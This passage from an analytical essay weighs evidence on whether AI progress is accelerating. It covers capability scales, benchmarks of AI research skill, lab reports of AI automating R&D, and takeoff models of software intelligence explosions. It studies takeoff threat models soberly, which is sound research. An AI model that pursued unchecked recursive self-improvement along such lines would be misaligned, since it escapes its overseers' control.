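WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. The acceleration may therefore not extend to AI capabilities in general.

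Epoch AI also had to choose its units before fitting any curves. It used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line in its results means exponential growth in hours. Measured in hours, the horizon would have been accelerating before reasoning models too.

Lewis offers another explanation, that the scale itself shifted toward reasoning. Developers and researchers create benchmarks to tell current models apart. Around the time reasoning models appeared, many new benchmarks were released, mostly testing what these models do best: mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Suppose that models' knowledge always improves by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 3. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 1.4 units a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 2.6. The index then rises 86% faster, even though knowledge and reasoning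 are each improving at the same rate as before.

Lewis found some support for this in the ECI data. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. But the difference could be harmless, since the ECI estimates each benchmark's slope and may correct for it. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and did not refit the index to the older or newer benchmarks alone because the data would have been too sparse.

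METR's measure might have a similar flaw, in which case the acceleration it shows would not be independent confirmation. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions, while most of the rest are longer projects. Long projects exaggerate small differences in reliability. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing ten steps in a row from about 60% to 90%. Progress appears to speed up at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks.

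One perverse effect of combining the two kinds of task is that passing more short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25% because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Since 2024, progress on the ECI has looked more like a single change of pace than a continuing acceleration. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. There are signs that the pace is changing again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Extending the September trend gives about 168 for November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the very top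 of that range.

### Which explosion claims survive a change of units?

Some rescalings are more reasonable than others. Lewis points out that people can often compare gaps as well as positions. For instance, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, hardly anyone would accept that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress in AI, which is a good reason not to treat hours as units of general capability. But many milder rescalings are still possible, and some would remove the acceleration of 2024.

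Claims that only compare systems don't depend on how capability is scaled. "Each generation of AI can build a better one" needs no units, and neither does Good's idea of a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Forecasts that give dates for particular achievements don't depend on the scale either. For example, whether an AI will be able to run a research project alone by 2028 is unaffected by whether we plot its progress as a line or as a hyperbola.

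Some comparisons of speed also survive. Suppose two laboratories start with equally capable models, and one of them improves twice as fast because AI does much of its research. If we replace the measure A with B = f(A), then

dB/dt = f′(A) × dA/dt

Both laboratories are at the same level, so f′(A) is the same for both and cancels when we divide one speed by the other. The ratio is 2 on any smooth scale that keeps the order. Whether AI assistance has doubled the speed of progress from today's level therefore doesn't depend on the units.

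The acceleration in the ECI isn't a comparison of this kind. The leading non-reasoning models scored between 126 and 138, and the leading reasoning models between 137 and 162, so the two groups hardly overlap. If each point above 137 represented three-sevenths as much capability as a point below it, the reasoning models' gain of 14 points a year would equal the non-reasoning models' gain of 6. However much capability each point represents, reasoning models took the lead sooner than the older approach could have. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 in December 2024, while the company's best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, scored 138 two months later.

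Whether intelligence becomes easier or harder to improve depends on the unit used to measure it. Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" for the design effort needed per unit of improvement in intelligence. In the earlier example, where A = 1/(1 − t) and B = t, suppose that design effort equals A throughout. Measured by A, intelligence improves at a rate of A², so recalcitrance is A/A², or 1/A, and falls as the system improves. When the same systems, built with the same effort, are measured by B, the rate is always 1, so recalcitrance is A and rises.

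The growth exponent is somewhat sturdier if we consider only measures that are powers of one another, as the area of a square is the second power of its side. If B = A^m, with m positive, the new exponent is

1 + (p − 1)/m

An exponent of 2 becomes 1.5 if we square the measure and 3 if we take its square root. Both values are still above 1, so growth that is hyperbolic on one of these measures is hyperbolic on all of them. Taking a logarithm is a more drastic change, and the ECI differs from the time horizon by a logarithm. Steady progress since late 2024 therefore has an exponent of 0 on the ECI and 1 when measured in hours.

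Someone arguing for an explosion could avoid the problem by measuring in hours and claiming only that AI can do longer and longer tasks. The exponent would then describe a real quantity. But the argument also needs longer time horizons to speed up AI development, and they may not do so in proportion. According to Lewis, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

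## Does skill at AI research go with general capability?

An AI can raise its own intelligence only if it is good at improving AI systems, so that skill has to rise along with its other abilities. The evidence for a general factor doesn't show that this happens, because no published factor analysis appears to include a set of AI research tasks. The benchmarks that Epoch AI correlated fall into four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering rather than other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them.

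### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test whether research skill goes with general capability by adding several AI research tasks to a varied battery of benchmarks. If it does, the new tasks should have high loadings on the general factor, and the remaining variance in their scores should be mostly measurement error. If that remaining variance were correlated across research tasks, research skill would be partly a separate ability. The link should also hold among models released at about the same time, because newer models are better at almost everything and release date alone could produce a correlation.

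AI research requires writing code, running experiments, choosing which experiments are worth running, and judging what the results mean, and these skills may not improve together. A model could be excellent at the first two and poor at the others. Most of the evidence comes from separate tests of these skills, each with its own sample of models.

### Writing code for research

METR's RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives pass-or-fail results for 37 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate at 97%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 62% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 45%. More than half of the models scored below 10%, and at least ten scored zero.

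With so many scores near zero, the results can't show much about how research engineering relates to general capability. They don't distinguish between the weakest models, so a correlation with any other benchmark would mostly reflect the difference between those models and the strong ones. Other data sets are even smaller. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* has seven tasks that test whether agents can invent new methods, but it covers only seven models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96.

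The RE-Bench results do allow a comparison between models of the same age. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both came out in February 2026, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded only 25% of the time, 72 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Pass-or-fail scoring can exaggerate such gaps, since a model that falls just short on every task scores zero. Still, a gap this large suggests that a general factor would leave much of the variation in research engineering performance unexplained. Claude models also took the top three places, which is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier analysis, where they stood out on an agentic component.

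### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. The eight tasks include selecting training data and training language models, and each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

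The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Among the leading models of each period, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Opus 5.5's improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14% larger than the experts', and this measure doubled about every 15 months, with no significant change of pace. The two findings are compatible because further gains late in an attempt are small and take a lot of computing, so a model that works more efficiently can save many hours without finishing far ahead.

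Separating the choice of experiments from the coding doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the main test.

### How closely does this skill follow the ECI?

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the logarithm of the compute multiplier with the ECI. A straight line explained 85% of the variance among the 17 leading models (a correlation of about 0.92). The benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, which helped determine the ECI, have a median rank correlation of 0.90 with it. TasteVal is new and its tasks are private, so its close fit is good evidence that skill at choosing experiments has risen along with general capability.

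However, a straight line based on release date alone explained 82% of the variance, nearly as much. Suppose the ECI correlates at 0.95 with release date among these models. Removing the effect of release date from both measures would leave a correlation of about 0.47 between them. With 17 models, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.78, so we couldn't tell whether more capable models choose better experiments than less capable ones released at the same time.

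The same problem arises when we compare TasteVal with RE-Bench. Eight models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Released | RE-Bench success rate | TasteVal compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 0% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 0.06 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7% | 0.07 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% | 0.12 |
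| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 35% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 0.40 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.92, but both columns mostly follow the order of release. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out within a few weeks of each other, and Opus 4.5 was much better at research engineering, while GPT-5.2 had more than twice the compute multiplier. One pair can't establish that the skills are separate, especially since the intervals for their compute multipliers overlap. A proper test would need many more models released in the same few months.

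Even a very high correlation would not show how much research skill increases with a given gain in general capability. The compute multiplier, used here to measure research skill, doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since. A gain of 14 points, about what the best reasoning models have gained in a year, would raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.9 at the old rate and 8.2 at the new one. At either rate, more capable models have more research skill, so the rank correlation could be perfect in both periods.

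### Judging ideas and results

The best models still have weaknesses in judging results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 was worse at this part of the work and rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck, yet it beat the experts overall, with a compute multiplier of 1.72.

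Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the lowest error that random variation would allow. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap around October 2030. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to use computing power to run the experiment.

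Choosing what to study is harder to test because it may take years to learn whether an idea was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance.

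*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models a collection of research literature that ended in 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with work that researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. This is a useful measure of whether models share human researchers' taste, but a proposal could differ from everything people published and still be better.

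The two tests show that being better than experts at choosing experiments doesn't guarantee human-level judgement about which projects to pursue. Neither shows that models' judgement improves more slowly than their general capability. Showing that would require scores from many models over time.

In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of research habits with AARRI-Bench, 82 tasks that resemble a research intern's work. They ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which a model uses files and tools. Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple harness did best, with a success rate of 68.3%, and the weakest combination scored 51.3%. In one task, the agent had to review a manuscript with fabricated data, in which every result ended in the same digits. Opus 4.7 noticed this in the Claude Code harness but missed it in the other two, and no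 other model noticed it.

AARRI-Bench divides its tasks into four categories: knowledge of a field's context, independent thinking, interaction with tools and people, and hands-on technical work. Across the 16 combinations, the published scores in these categories correlate at only 0.19 on average, although all six correlations are positive. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between ordinary benchmarks.

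The four skills could still be related. The hands-on category has only 14 tasks, so passing one more raises a score by 7 percentage points, almost as much as the standard deviation between combinations. The 16 combinations use only seven models, all fairly capable. Wang and colleagues also looked for tasks that people find easy and agents often get wrong, which probably weakens the relation with general capability.

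Some forecasters think that research can sustain its own acceleration only if AI proposes truly new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5 to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found no major component that was new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. The tasks therefore may not need such ideas, and the result doesn't show that models are worse than people at having them.

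### Uneven performance inside laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that AI agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday of human labour. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a very small part of what the agents wrote.

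OpenAI published a further study in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents, working without human help, completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. Both are routine parts of building AI, so the agents' skill is very uneven even within the practical side of research.

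The correlation between two skills depends on how models differ from one another, so this unevenness is not evidence of a weak correlation. Suppose three successive models succeed at monitoring 60%, 70% and 79% of the time, and at inference code 5%, 15% and 25%. The two skills correlate almost perfectly, although every model is much better at monitoring.

The unevenness matters more for the speed of research, because of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. If inference code takes up a fifth of a project's time and agents can't speed it up, research can go at most five times as fast, however good they become at everything else. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

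Anthropic has tried to estimate how much of its research AI already does, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) is part of an effort to make such progress public. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. It used Claude to investigate how much of the work in each category AI was doing, and a separate Claude model to rate the level of automation. According to these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from high-level instructions under human supervision. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

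Claude's ratings of its own contribution could be biased, and the share of work it leads does not directly measure its skill. That share could rise quickly even if skill improved at a steady pace. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and Claude can lead every task below a certain level. Raising that level by 1.7 standard deviations would increase its share from 1% to 26%, and raising it by the same amount again would bring the share to about 85%.

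These figures show that AI contributes a lot to building AI, which is more direct evidence than any benchmark correlation. But they leave open whether the contribution rises with general capability, because companies also give their agents better tools and researchers learn which tasks to hand over.

### From progress in mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

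This inference could rest on the assumption that mathematics and AI research depend on the same general ability. Suppose the two correlate at 0.73, the average correlation between benchmarks in Ilić and Gignac's study. A model three standard deviations above average in mathematics would then be about 2.2 above average in research, with a 95% range from 0.9 to 3.5. But this prediction applies to models that became good at mathematics in the usual way. If a developer concentrated on mathematics, the gain in research could be much smaller. In experiments on small models, mathematics training helped other subjects unevenly.

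A second argument is that models could become good at AI research through direct training, even without a general factor. In mathematics, a computer can often check an answer, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems. AI research also produces measurable results, such as a trained model's error on new text. If developers can use those results as rewards, the training methods that worked in mathematics may work in AI research too.

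This argument seems stronger, but practice in research costs much more. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on an H100 chip at $2.50, so using the full computing budget for one TasteVal attempt costs $100. A million such attempts would cost $100 million, before paying for the agents. Experiments at leading companies can be far larger. Developers could reduce the cost by running smaller experiments, if the lessons still apply to larger ones.

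Much research also lacks a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two models on four tasks without giving them the scoring function or the data for checking their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had the scoring function. Still, the results are some evidence that progress on problems with clear answers overstates progress on the rest of research.

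In a debate with other AI researchers on November 27, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, considerably later than Patel's forecast, though full automation presumably requires much more than matching the best AI researchers. Rapid progress in mathematics should make Patel's forecast more believable, but settling the disagreement also requires evidence about tasks that are expensive to try and hard to score.

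### Could research skill amplify itself alone?

Suppose future studies found that research tasks had low loadings on the general factor. Self-amplification could still happen, because an AI that was good at research might use that skill to build a better researcher. Let R be research skill and G be ability at everything else, with

dR/dt = cR

dG/dt = aR

Here c sets how quickly research skill improves itself, and a sets how much research raises other abilities. G doesn't appear in the first equation, so being better at law or translation doesn't help the AI do research. R still grows exponentially. If a is zero, only R grows. If a is above zero, G eventually grows at the same percentage rate as R, and G/R settles at a/c.

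A low loading would therefore count against the idea that general intelligence raises itself, but not against a loop in which research skill raises itself. Whether that loop would also raise other abilities depends on what the research produces. Several of TasteVal's tasks involve selecting training data and training language models. Better methods for these could improve many abilities, so a is probably above zero. The loop would stay narrow if the AI mostly found methods that helped only with research, such as better ways to practise experiment design.

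A low loading could also occur just because nearly all models failed the research tasks, as many did on RE-Bench. In that case, it would not help predict what would happen once models began to succeed.

Research skill can improve without a more capable model. With the same training, Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning effort and 1.29 at its highest. A company could therefore get better experiments by spending more on the model's reasoning. But this is self-amplifying only if the resulting discoveries fund more reasoning or make it more efficient.

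The equation for R also treats research skill as one quantity. If AI became much better at choosing experiments but not at choosing problems or checking results, those tasks could still slow research. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent rate of improvement into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, better research taste can be enough to make each doubling of AI's effect on research speed come faster than the last. Using TasteVal's rate raised the share of simulations in which this happens from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve just as quickly, but the results from TASTE and IdeaTaste give some reason to doubt this.

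That calculation assumes that taste improves by a fixed proportion for each point gained on the ECI, so it also doesn't describe a loop in research skill alone. If research skill stopped rising with general capability, the forecast would no longer apply.

Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar calculation with an economic model of AI research. In the model, progress could sustain itself over most of the plausible range for the benefits of better researchers, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research spending went to people. If people received a third of the spending, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and it could not do so at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

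## What do takeoff models measure instead of intelligence?

Takeoff models forecast how quickly AI might improve once it does much of its own research. Many recent ones have no variable for intelligence. Instead, they model growth in software efficiency, which is how much AI performance or AI labour developers get from a given amount of computing. For example, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explicitly uses "intelligence" to mean "algorithm quality".

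### Efficiency and effective compute

Software can become more efficient in two ways. Training efficiency rises when developers need less computing to train a model to a given level of ability. Runtime efficiency rises when a finished model needs less computing to do the same work. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers and a better algorithm halves the computing each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000.

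Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. A developer that triples its physical compute and doubles its training efficiency has six times as much effective compute, so it can train a model that would have needed six times the original physical compute under the old methods.

Unlike the ECI, efficiency has a true zero and a natural unit. Doubling it always means doing the same work with half the compute, so it is meaningful to say that efficiency doubles every year or to state its growth exponent. But a more efficient model isn't necessarily more capable.

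### How efficiency could feed on itself

Many takeoff models borrow an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 24% each time efficiency doubles.

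With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant and the growth exponent p is 1 − β. This is below 1, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The workforce has to keep growing to hold that rate steady.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing available to run AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

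L = CA

Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the basic growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also uses up easy ideas, which subtracts β. When λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and efficiency grows faster than any exponential.

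Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so that p = 1.1. If efficiency starts at 1 and the constant is also 1, the equation is dA/dt = A^1.1. To solve it, we can look at A^(−0.1), which falls by 0.1 in every unit of time. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero at t = 10, and at that moment A becomes infinite. In full,

A = 1 / (1 − t/10)^10

The table compares this with exponential growth that starts at the same rate.

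| Time | Efficiency, p = 1.1 | Efficiency, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 9 | 10 billion | 8,103 |
| 10 | infinite | 22,026 |

The two curves are only about 5% apart at t = 1, when efficiency has almost tripled. With ordinary noisy data, it would be hard to tell which curve AI progress was following.

### The same threshold in doublings

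Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) derives the same threshold without calculus. In its toy model, AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the efficiency of the software. The first doubling takes one AI researcher two months and two papers. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and the one after that takes four researchers 18 papers and four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

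In both cases, each doubling requires more papers than the last. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress accelerates when the number of papers required less than doubles.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson measure the returns to research by counting how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Software progress accelerates when returns are above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that the corresponding number in Jones's equation is λ/β.

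The ratio alone doesn't determine how fast efficiency grows. It is 1.25 in the worked case and would still be 1.25 if λ were 1 and β were 0.8, but p would then be 1.2 and efficiency would become infinite at t = 5 instead of t = 10. Duplicated work therefore affects the pace of growth even when it doesn't prevent acceleration.

Researchers can estimate the ratio before AI automates anything. For efficiency to grow at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. So if the human workforce grows by 4% a year and efficiency by 5%, λ/β is about 1.25. But the estimates are rough. For the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data, Epoch AI found a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but none was statistically significant. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the data and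 models behind such estimates flawed.

### Why nobody expects infinity

Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes efficiency will become infinite. Modelers expect the equation to stop fitting before then, much as exponential growth in an animal population stops when food runs out. Eth and Davidson give two physical reasons for a limit: signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of algorithms, one of which must be the best. Returns to research would fall as software approached such limits, and they might start falling much earlier.

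The distance to the limit can matter more than which side of the threshold we are on. Suppose software can become at most 1,000 times as efficient. With p = 1.1, it reaches that limit at about t = 5. With p = 1, it takes until 6.9, and with p = 0.9, where the percentage growth rate keeps falling, until about 10. The "explosion" takes half as long as the "fizzle", which is a real difference but much less dramatic than the difference between infinite and finite. If the limit were a trillionfold, the times would be about 9.4 for p = 1.1 and 148 for p = 0.9.

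a gap so wide that the threshold would matter a great deal.

### How long does each cycle take?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in efficiency immediately helped produce the next. Real improvements come in cycles, because a developer has to find a better method, test it, and often train a new model before the improvement can help produce another. The central result of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concerns the length of these cycles, which Ord calls the generation time.

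If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, efficiency can't become infinite by any finite date, because only finitely many cycles fit before that date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose each cycle adds the square of current efficiency. Starting from 1, efficiency grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Every value is finite, whereas under the continuous version of the same rule (p = 2), efficiency becomes infinite at t = 1.

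The worked case changes just as much. If researchers could put their improvements to use only once per unit of time, efficiency at t = 10 would be about 7,900 instead of infinite. This is even less than continuous exponential growth would give, because gains could not compound between updates.

Growth can become infinite in finite time only if the cycle times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total and efficiency has no upper limit. In Yudkowsky's example of AIs that design their own chips, each cycle takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite. Adding just 1 to efficiency in every cycle would be enough to make it infinite by the end of that time. But if the cycles take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month and so on, their total has no limit, and efficiency can't become infinite by a finite date, however much it improves per cycle.

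Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, but those affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that growth begins at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the cycles, settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off.

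Ord points out that a measure's growth rate can keep rising forever without the measure ever becoming infinite. So if an AI measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it won't necessarily become infinite, although the basic growth equation suggests that p is above 1 and that it will. This isn't very reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, developers would still make a decade of progress every year.

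### An explosion of labour

Ord argues that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. The same amount of computing runs more and more AI researchers, who are no more intelligent than the first ones. He considers this something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than improving efficiency. This is reasonable, but only if the rest of the model is right. If the need to run experiments slows research, for example, actual progress could be slower than the model predicts.

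Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) converts gains in software efficiency into years of AI progress. Effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency on fixed hardware counts as three years. The paper gives a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year. This conversion doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but it assumes that a gain from software alone produces the same abilities as an equal gain from software and additional chips together.

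*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where progress in one can help research in another. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. AI contributes to growth in the model by taking over research tasks, so the model requires an assumption about which tasks AI can do, but no measure of how intelligent AI is.

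The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes closer to modelling ability. It measures research effort as the number of experiments researchers can run, multiplied by their "research taste", meaning how well they choose and interpret experiments. Software efficiency grows according to Jones's equation, which increases the effective compute for training. AIs trained with more effective compute have better coding skills and taste, so their experiments achieve more.

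Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. If computing and the number of experiments are fixed, taste is proportional to A^m, and

dA/dt = k A^m A^(1−β) = k A^(1+m−β)

This is the earlier result with m in place of λ. If m is 0.5 and β is 0.4, p is again 1.1. But in the labour model, efficiency drives growth by adding researchers of the same quality, while here it does so by making researchers better. The claim that taste rises by a fixed proportion with effective compute is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, restricted to one skill and stated precisely enough to test.

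| Model | What grows | How efficiency becomes ability | When growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software, on fixed hardware | They count a gain in ability as the gain in efficiency that would help research equally | Returns to research are above 1 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Technology in several sectors, and economic output | AI takes over research tasks | The feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns |
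| AI Futures Project | Software efficiency and effective compute | Effective compute improves coding and research taste | For taste alone, m is larger than β |

### Has the single quantity gone away?

Eth and Davidson's toy labour model doesn't use a scale of intelligence. Every AI researcher in it has the same ability throughout, and only their number changes. The model doesn't require benchmark scores to have a general factor either.

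The model requires the first AI systems that do research to be able to do everything AI research involves, because the equation L = CA treats all AI labour as interchangeable. A million copies of an AI that could write code but not choose experiments would supply plenty of coding labour, but they still couldn't choose experiments.

To see how much this matters, suppose that AI does a share s of research and a fixed number of people do the rest, with total labour

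L = (CA)^s H^(1−s)

where H is human labour. The growth exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β. In the worked case it is above 1 only if s is above 0.8, so AI would have to do more than four-fifths of the work. Even this is generous, because the formula allows additional AI work to make up for a shortage of human work. If people remain a bottleneck on some essential task, p eventually falls to 1 − β, or 0.6.

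Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, effective compute determines how quickly this happens. As the AI Futures Project explains, both divide AI research and development into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. Effective compute is therefore very like a single scale of intelligence, since AI can do more of the tasks as it rises, until it can do them all. The evidence that training on one subject helps others unevenly is a reason to doubt that one number is enough, because the tasks AI can do also depend on what developers train it for.

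Eth and Davidson also use the same single quantity when they count improvements in ability. They say that such an improvement "doubles" software if it increases AI's research output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This unit is sensible, and it guarantees that the quantity in the equation is useful for building AI, but it also means that the same improvement can have very different sizes at different times.

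Suppose a project takes an AI 100 hours, half of them coding and half judging results. A new version that codes ten times as fast finishes in 55 hours, so research output rises by 82%, or about 0.86 of a doubling. Another tenfold speedup in coding cuts the time only to 50.5 hours, which raises output by about 0.12 of a doubling. Each doubling of efficiency, however, allows twice as many copies to do both kinds of work. So an estimate of returns based on past gains in efficiency may not apply to future gains in ability, particularly if those gains are uneven.

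Research needs experiments as well as researchers, so fixed computing can also limit its progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses the dispute over how far researchers and experiments can substitute for each other. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing that experiments need. Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic progress made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. That helps most when a small experiment is a good guide to a large one. If researchers must test each idea on a model as large as the best current ones, a developer with fixed hardware may not be able to run many more tests, however many AI researchers it has.

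Even if AI could do every research task, a labour explosion might not make it good at everything else. Ord notes that some measures of AI can become infinite while others stay modest. If an AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its score only reaches 100%, and it may still be bad at other tasks. Ord also says that, with current methods, an AI with unlimited effective compute might solve every problem whose answer a computer can check and still do poorly in fields where nobody has a reliable way to score the answers.

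## Does one efficiency figure hold for every task and scale?

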